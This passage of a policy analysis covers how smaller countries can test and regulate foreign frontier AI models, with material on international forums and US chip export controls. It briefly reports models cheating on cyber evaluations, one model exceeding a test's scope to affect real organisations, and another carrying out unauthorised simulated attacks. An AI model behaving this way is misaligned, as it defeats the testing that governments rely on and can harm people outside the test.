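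Regulating developers can serve a country's own interests too. If an AI agent attacks European computers, Europeans bear the damage, and only the developer can fix the model. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, claims that such an attack has already happened and calls for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. Defences against misuse would reduce the damage, and the EU can build them while also regulating developers, though Leicht is right that experts' time and political attention are limited.

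Changes in American politics also weaken the argument about reputation. After the 2026 incidents, the head of Anthropic proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous training, so American politicians who support such a law no longer need to take the idea from the EU.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) offers a different answer to weak bargaining power. The Brussels think tank, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, recommends that the EU form a "credible countermodel" with the middle powers. They would agree on common priorities, and the EU would combine regulation with competition law to make power over AI less concentrated. Countries acting together would be harder to threaten one at a time. But CERRE also wants the EU to move toward more moderate state control, so it doesn't support regulating developers as heavily as possible.

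Leicht's strongest prediction remains untested. Developers have answered the Commission's questions, but it has not yet ordered one to delay, retrain or withdraw a profitable model, which is when a developer would have most reason to ask Washington for help. The evidence so far suggests that a very large importer can obtain information and some routine safety work, but it doesn't show that the importer can make a developer give up something valuable against the wishes of the developer's host government.

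### What this means for a small importer

A small country has much less of this power. In the earlier example, the developer would retrain its model to keep €100 million in the EU, but it would leave a market worth €3 million if that country alone made the same demand. Kenya's economy is less than 1% the size of the EU's, so a requirement that only Kenya imposed would have to be very cheap to comply with for a developer to accept it.

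A small importer can do better by asking for something the developer already has. If the developer has retrained its model for the EU and sells that version everywhere, it can meet an identical Kenyan rule at almost no cost and keep the €3 million. Kenya could likewise use the developer's EU model report instead of designing its own form. It would have to accept the EU's priorities, and the report might not cover Swahili or the ways Kenyan banks use the model. Extra tests would be a better way to cover those gaps, and Kenya could run them itself or share them with its neighbours.

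Dependence on a model also limits what a government can threaten. Ordering a developer to withdraw the model harms the hospitals and companies that rely on it, and the harm grows as they rely on it more. The threat is more believable before a model becomes established, or when a competitor's model can replace it quickly. A fine avoids this problem, but the developer can leave a small country instead of paying.

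A government must also consider what else the host country could withdraw. A country that sells most of its exports to the United States, or relies on it for defence, could lose far more in a trade dispute than it gains from an AI safety rule. Joining with other importers reduces this risk only if members stay in the group when the United States offers one of them a better deal.

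## How testing and oversight are divided between countries

A small country can sometimes use safety evidence that a developer has produced for a larger one. Whether it should trust that evidence depends on who tested the model, how much access they had, and whether another government could delay the testing or keep the results private.

### What a government needs to judge a model

A government that wants to run its own tests can hire staff and build facilities, but to test a closed model it needs the developer's help with almost everything else.

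| What testers need | Why it matters | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | The developer can still fix a fault, and others can prepare for the model | The developer, if its own government doesn't object |
| A version without safeguards | Refusals can hide what the model is able to do | The developer of a closed model; anyone with the skill to retrain an open-weight one |
| Skilled staff | Badly run tests give misleading scores | The testing government |
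| Secure facilities | A capable model may act outside the test | The testing government |
| The developer's own results | They cover the training period and tests that outsiders can't repeat | The developer, or a government that can demand them |

A chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack may lack the ability, or its safeguards may be blocking it. Criminals often find ways around refusals, so testers measuring a dangerous ability prefer to have the safeguards switched off. They can test the safeguards separately.

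Even without safeguards, a model may not show its full ability in a simple test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls drawing out that ability "capability elicitation" and warns that results can be badly wrong without it. A model may also score well because it saw the questions in training, so the guide suggests keeping some private. AISI has found that AI agents do better when they can use more computing power than standard tests allow, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A score from a public test could therefore be too low or too high.

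AISI also learned how much secure facilities matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm, and has since improved its isolation and monitoring. A new institute with a small staff should probably not start with the most dangerous tests, since even one of the world's best-funded public testing bodies made this mistake.

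The European Commission can legally demand documents and access to models on the EU market. Britain has more testing experience, but it relies on developers to provide documents and access voluntarily.

### Britain's voluntary access

The British government set up AISI in November 2023. In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models together and share access to them. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has since signed research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

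Developers benefit from sharing models with AISI before release because they can learn about weaknesses privately, before criminals exploit them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. But AISI can't legally require a company to share a model unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power.

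### The September 2026 request

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add American and foreign partners quickly. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. That same week, AISI tested OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra, so it still had access to models from at least one American developer.

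On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the UK's AI Security Institute new models until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, linked the request to that week's launches.

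The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official noted that the developers were "American companies" and said Washington had followed the same policy for every new frontier model. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, though Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request.

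On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Neither Reuters nor Butcher explains what, if anything, Britain offered in return.

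The order of events is not entirely clear. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but most reports describe a request. Anthropic had withheld the model about three weeks before the request became public, so the White House may have asked earlier in private, or Anthropic may have expected the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI may have lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for closer to five weeks.

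### What access by consent is worth

AISI needed consent from both the developers and the US government, although the government had no formal role in AISI's arrangements with the developers. No report mentions a legal order, but a request may have been enough after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

The US government understandably wanted to secure American systems first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so delaying British access to the model leaves them less time to prepare. The delay also prevents a second set of testers from examining the model when the developer can most easily fix the problems they find.

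A British law requiring tests would be of limited help. Parliament could forbid companies to sell an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. If British law required access for testing and the American government forbade it, an American company would probably obey its own government and delay its British launch. The law might be more effective with Google DeepMind, which has a laboratory and staff in London. But Butcher reports that the October reversal covered its models too, which suggests that even a developer working largely in Britain may have been subject to the American request.

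A testing body that depends on companies' consent for access could also become reluctant to criticise them. There is some evidence that this hasn't happened at AISI. On 28 September, while the American request still stood, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders can't tell what AISI has chosen not to publish.

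The episode ended well for Britain, but Kenya or Chile would have had less bargaining power. Britain has a close intelligence relationship with the United States and a testing body that American companies find useful.

### Testing Kimi K3

Importing countries have more freedom with open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, any government with enough hardware can test the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and publish the results without asking anyone.

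Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 23 July, so they ran their tests before the weights were due. CAISI (2026) does not state how the two bodies got access or whether Moonshot AI agreed, but it does state that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

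The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a public benchmark and in a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. Each of the benchmark's 41 tasks requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave the model ten attempts at it. They compared the results with those of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, and with those of leading American models whose safeguards they had switched off.

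| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 41-task benchmark | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher than Kimi K3 |
| Tasks on which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore suggests that the model could attack a small, poorly protected company once someone had given it a way in, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a well-defended bank. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

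The assessment covered only cyber abilities, and the model's overall score is uncertain because it is based on a single benchmark. Still, two governments produced a useful comparison within a week of a foreign model's release. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, describes the assessment as AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model.

The drawback is that Britain and the United States could not test Kimi K3 freely until it was too late to prevent its release, and Moonshot AI did not have to change it in response to their findings. Their comparison was also soon out of date. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's next model had matched an American model from June on three new simulated networks. Tests like these are mainly useful for giving importers a few months'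 warning of what criminals will be able to run on their own computers.

### Three ways to divide the work

If every country tested every model, none would have to trust another's results, but most countries don't have the staff, and developers could not serve them all. If twenty governments each tested a model for two weeks, one after another, it would take 40 weeks, and developers release new models far more often than that. Testing in parallel would be faster but would still need the developer's experts in twenty places. Each extra facility that held a copy of the model's weights would also give thieves another target.

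Importers could instead rely on the host's tests. The host has the best access to the models and can act on what it finds. However, the American tests are now mostly secret, and even unclassified results can arrive late. According to the Just Security article, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. A host also tests for its own concerns. American officials have little reason to check how a model gives medical advice in Swahili, and they may not want to publish a fault in a product that earns American companies billions.

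Groups of importing countries could share the work of testing. Each member might test for what it knows best and accept the others' results for the rest. The EU does something similar by having one AI Office supervise frontier models for 27 countries.

An example with invented figures shows how much a second team of testers can add. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults and the host's testers find 80 of them. A second team that finds 60% of the remaining faults would leave only 8. An equally good third team would leave about 3, and a twentieth would find almost nothing new.

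That calculation assumes that the teams use different methods. If no team's methods can find 10 of the 20 faults that the host missed, 14 remain after the second team's tests and about 12 after the third's. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they lead every tester to miss the same faults. A group of importers therefore gains most from having one or two strong testing bodies that design some of their own tests and don't depend on the host for funding or conclusions.

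### What bank supervisors learned from BCCI

Governments have faced this problem before with international banks, though bank supervisors use "home" and "host" differently. They call the country where a bank has its headquarters the "home" country, which corresponds to an AI developer's host country. They call a country where the bank has a foreign branch a "host" country, which corresponds to an importing country.

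Since 1975, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, has published principles for dividing the work of supervising international banks. The supervisor in a bank's home country oversees its operations worldwide, while local supervisors oversee the offices in their own countries. They exchange information, so a supervisor in Nairobi doesn't have to examine a bank's business in London or New York.

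This division failed with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its parent company was registered in Luxembourg, its main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was formally responsible for the parent but saw only a small part of the group's business. No supervisor had a full view of the group, and until 1987 different firms audited the two main subsidiaries. BCCI used these gaps to hide large losses and fraud. In the late 1980s, supervisors in several countries formed a joint committee to monitor the bank, but they did not close it until July 1991.

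In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with minimum standards. One capable authority should supervise each international bank as a whole, and both the bank's home country and the host country should consent before it opens an office abroad. If the home country falls short of the standards, the host country's supervisor can restrict the bank or refuse to let it in. Countries have written similar rules into their own laws, though the standards are not a treaty.

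A frontier developer could also have its research in one country, its data centres in another and its sales company in a third, and each government might assume that another was checking the model. The 1992 standards suggest that importers should agree which authority is responsible for the whole developer and ask for proof that it is doing the job. If it was not, importers would have less power than bank supervisors, because a foreign branch holds deposits and assets that a local supervisor can protect or freeze, while a developer can serve customers without an office in the country.

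### What aviation learned from the 737 MAX

Aviation relies even more on the host, the country where the manufacturer designs the aircraft. The host examines and certifies the design. Other countries issue their own approvals, but under agreements with the host they usually accept most of its work, because few could afford to repeat every test.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and European regulators approved it that month, relying largely on the FAA. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and didn't fully understand how powerful the software had become during development. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

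China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March 2019. European regulators carried out their own review and test flights before approving the aircraft's return in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and they added some conditions beyond the FAA's.

Importers relied on the FAA's expertise but kept the legal power to ground the aircraft and enough engineers to check the repair. An AI importer that accepts American test results should keep equivalent legal powers and technical staff, even if it rarely uses them. It should also find out how much of the host country's testing the developer did itself. AI testers depend on developers much as the FAA depended on Boeing, which knew more about the software than the FAA did.

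The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation regulators can inspect a fixed design, while an AI developer may update a model every few weeks. Grounding an aircraft also stops it from crashing, but forbidding hospitals to use a dangerous model doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using it against them.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that draws on the international regulation of aviation, shipping and money laundering. An international body would set standards for civilian AI, check whether each country's regulator enforced them on companies, and certify the countries that passed. Members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to them.

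The system would suit small importers, which would need to trust one international body instead of examining each model. It could also give developers a reason to lobby for rules that meet the standard, as Anthropic might in Washington if its foreign sales depended on American certification. Because the system leaves out military AI, governments would not have to open their most secret projects to inspectors.

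In aviation, the United States already checks whether other countries' regulators meet international standards. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's did not, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023. Mexico had a strong reason to improve its regulator because its airlines needed the American market.

With frontier AI, it is the members who depend on the hosts, the United States and China. Neither host would clearly meet a demanding standard, since American federal testing is voluntary and China's compulsory assessments deal mainly with content. Members would then have to give up almost all frontier models until Washington or Beijing changed its rules, and few would do that. A standard that both hosts could meet today would avoid this problem but wouldn't improve safety much. The export restrictions could hurt the hosts more, because the Netherlands,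 Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make things that frontier developers need. But those countries would be risking their most valuable industries and, in some cases, American military protection.

The proposal would work best if the United States or China joined early and wanted the other to follow. Importers could help write the standard, but they probably could not impose it on a host that refused.

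### What the international forums commit anyone to

None of the arrangements that existed by late 2026 went nearly as far.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing; members exchange methods |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing enforceable; signers make voluntary promises |
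| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November 2026 | Addressed to all countries | Nothing; it asks governments to agree a framework |
| US–China talks, September and November 2026 | The two host countries | No published duty to test models or limit them |

The testing network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member.

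Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide for outside testers. It covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's abilities and keep proper records, but not how to interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and AI agents, which matter a great deal for frontier models. The members plan to cover agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

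The guide could still save a new institute in Nairobi months of work. The French institute, another member, has published advice for testers with little money. It suggests identifying the decision a test will inform, then running cheap tests to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. But the network doesn't give the Kenyan institute any right to the models. CAISI (2026) has also said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, so the network isn't a neutral scientific body.

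The Just Security article proposes expanding the network's work into permanent joint assessments among close partners, which could include non-members such as India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. This is practical, since AISI and CAISI have already carried out one joint assessment. But the proposal concerns Chinese models, and one aim is to make American restrictions on them look less like protectionism. Importers would benefit more if the same group also tested American models and published the results.

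The Paris Call grew out of talks in October between President Macron, other leaders, AI companies and researchers. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron named three priorities after the talks: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The final text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

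The companies that signed Macron's Paris Call include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and the countries include France and Canada. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts and ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

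The Call adds little for the EU, because those four companies had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by law. Canada has no such law, so the promise of shared alerts could be more useful there. Its usefulness will depend on whether a company that has just had an embarrassing incident tells the Canadian government.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Every importer has a seat at the UN, but not every importer is part of the Paris Call or the network. Guterres cannot make law, though, and any binding framework would need the consent of the countries it bound. Britain may get another opportunity in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large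 economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use the presidency to seek common safety standards.

The United States and China have the authority the other forums lack. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China in September 2026, along with a channel for discussing AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

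A short agreement between the US and Chinese governments could do more for safety than a long one among importers, because each of the two can give orders to its own developers. For example, they could agree that neither would allow a model's release until its testers had checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Importers would benefit without paying for the tests, but they would have no say in what the tests covered. The incident channel also runs only between Washington and Beijing, so a third country whose hospitals were under attack would have to wait for one of them to pass on the warning.

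## Export controls on chips and computing power

Trager and colleagues proposed that countries with adequate AI rules should stop exporting specialised chips to countries without them. The United States already controls who can buy the best AI chips, but it sets the conditions alone, and most of them concern China rather than safety. Because almost every leading AI chip is subject to American law, any country that wants a large AI data centre has to take those conditions into account.

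### How a chip control works

An export control requires a seller to get government permission, usually a licence, before transferring certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system under a 2018 law. BIS defines controlled chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest category.

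Whether the seller needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, who will own it and how they will use it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also checks where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based, so it treats the Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese. Officials review some licence applications with a presumption of approval or denial and judge others case by case.

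Export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. If a Malaysian dealer sells a server to a company in Thailand, that is a re-export and may need its own licence. Even a sale between two companies inside Malaysia may need one.

US export law can also apply to chips that have never been in the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", it can cover a product made abroad if the maker used certain American software, technology or equipment. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that most advanced chips depend on at least some of these. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia might therefore need a US licence. TSMC has good reason to comply because it needs American suppliers, but a small trading company may have no such reason. Gibson Dunn suggests that BIS has claimed more authority abroad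 than it can enforce.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Chinese companies could still buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries or rent computing power from data centres there. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to close both routes.

The American AI diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers. Eighteen allies kept almost unrestricted access: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence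 Diffusion Export*, faced limits on how much they could buy.

It was also the first American rule to control the weights of closed AI models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including those that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

### What Singapore could have bought

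Singapore is a close American partner, but the rule put it in the middle group. According to Gibson Dunn, the US government believed that countries in this group had not yet adopted controls on chips and compute like its own.

| Buyer | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company or university | About 1,700 chips a year | No licence needed |
| Buyers of larger amounts, all together | About 50,000 chips in 2025–27 | A licence, which BIS would normally grant until the quota ran out |
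| A Singaporean data-centre company with special approval | About 320,000 chips over two years | Security checks, audits and regular reports |
| An American cloud company with special approval | 7% of its worldwide AI compute | At least half of its compute stays in the United States |

These numbers of H100-class chips are approximate because the legal limits were set in total processing performance (TPP). The figure for a single company comes from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, and the limit for a specially approved national company comes from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

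To get the 320,000 chips, a Singaporean company would have had to satisfy BIS about its owners, buildings, suppliers and staff. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the company would also have had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment. It could not have rented AI computing power to Chinese users, and quarterly limits would have kept its clusters about a year behind the size that BIS thought frontier training would need.

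Singapore could have obtained more chips than its country quota of 50,000, partly because a country could double its quota through an agreement with Washington (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By a rough calculation, even the basic quota of 50,000 H100s, running together at 40% of their top speed, could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But Singapore's buyers would have had to share those chips, and the quota had to last three years.

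### Objections and rescission

SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the rule reached far beyond frontier training by imposing worldwide licensing and national quotas on mainstream products, regardless of the buyer's purpose or the size of the cluster. The association feared that this would undermine American leadership.

The rule also divided the EU's single market. A cloud company could have built freely in Germany but would have had to count every chip it installed in Poland. Rhodium Group added that some of the limits made little commercial sense and might soon be out of date. A week after BIS published the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model with abilities close to those of OpenAI's o1. This made some people doubt that limiting chips would keep China far behind, although DeepSeek said a shortage of chips was holding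 it back.

The case for quotas was that every foreign data centre creates another route for diverting chips to China. As CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains, cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and subsidies, not for American security. The quotas at least limited how many chips could be diverted through any one country, and importers knew in advance roughly how many they could expect.

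On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Formal repeal took another 18 months, leaving companies unsure how much of the earlier guidance still applied. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to buy advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump officials disputed whether the rules had ever let these subsidiaries buy the chips without a licence.

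### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration replaced quotas with separate deals. In July 2025 it also set up a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) said that export controls would still apply.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements with both countries to build frontier data centres. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. That annual figure is ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for three years.

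In return, the Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent chips from reaching other countries, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. G42 had already sold its Chinese investments and begun removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. HUMAIN, the Saudi company, has said it will not buy from Huawei.

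The first licences were much smaller than the headline figure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and HUMAIN each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that its announcement did not spell out. Because the terms are private, it is hard for other importers to know what they would have to offer, and few could match the Gulf states' money and energy.

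The Gulf deals also create a security problem for the United States. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that no agreement with a local government can guarantee the physical safety of data centres, and that the United States might have to make new defence commitments to protect them.

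### Selling to China

In December 2025, Trump announced that American companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if the US government received 25% as a fee, according to Pillsbury. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets several conditions:

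- The chip scores below 21,000 TPP, and its memory is slower than a set limit.
- Sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments to China and Macau total no more than half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists any remote users in China and seven other places, or with a parent company there.

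If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. But BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies operating outside China. It might license an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai, but would probably refuse if the same company wanted to use it in Malaysia.

China doesn't always want American chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Refusing them gives Chinese chipmakers more customers but slows the companies that need computing power now.

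### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026, the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

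Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule sets the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need about ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the rule also covers a lot of business far below the frontier. But a higher threshold would have let a Chinese developer rent moderate amounts of computing power from many separate data centres. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

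Suppose a Malaysian company owns 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to Chinese customers. It must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future chips. If it cuts the Chinese share to 700, it no longer needs that licence, but its suppliers still need a country licence to ship it new chips because it is in Malaysia. An American cloud company operating nearby can receive new chips without a country licence, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Both companies face the same limit on Chinese customers, but the American company can expand with much less uncertainty.

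The US Commerce Department has also threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the controls, or to tighten chip licensing for them. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to enforce American rules at its own expense, even though it had no vote on them.

Singapore's government responded cautiously to the new US rule on AI chip exports. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The government also said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom.

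### Smuggling and chip-security bills

One reason for American concern is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Singapore is also investigating the company, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the American investigation and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

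Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move into China. CNAS estimated the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single H100 is small enough to carry, and a company can hide the buyer behind several dealers.

Members of Congress have proposed tracking the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported, and would require exporters to report chips that are diverted. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out Shenzhen but not Kuala Lumpur.

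This would help catch smugglers, but a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it. The November rule is meant to address that problem by controlling shipments to the data centre, because existing law covers the movement of goods more clearly than the rental of computing power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access.

Tracking could also put buyers off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. An importing government might have the same worry about chips that run its hospitals or tax system, even if the chips could only check location.

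### Two different planning problems

The United States has to weigh the danger of chips reaching China against lost sales and the risk that overly strict rules could push importers towards Chinese suppliers. Rhodium Group argued in early 2025 that China could still make capable AI chips with older equipment, partly because Dutch and Japanese companies continued to service machines already in Chinese factories. China's limited supply gave the United States time to win customers elsewhere, but strict rules waste some of that time.

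An importer has to commit money before it knows what the United States will allow. Suppose a Brazilian company spends $300 million on a building and power supply that are worthless without advanced chips, and there is a 20% chance that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the licence. The expected loss is $60 million. To offset it, the company needs an extra $75 million in profit if BIS approves. Some projects won't be profitable enough to justify that risk, even if BIS would eventually have approved all of them.

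Importers also have to decide how much Chinese business to give up. A data centre may lose its supply of chips if it accepts Chinese tenants, who may be among its best customers. American security conditions can include visits and audits, which are reasonable for a commercial data centre but harder to accept for one that holds government records.

### Can importers regulate through data centres?

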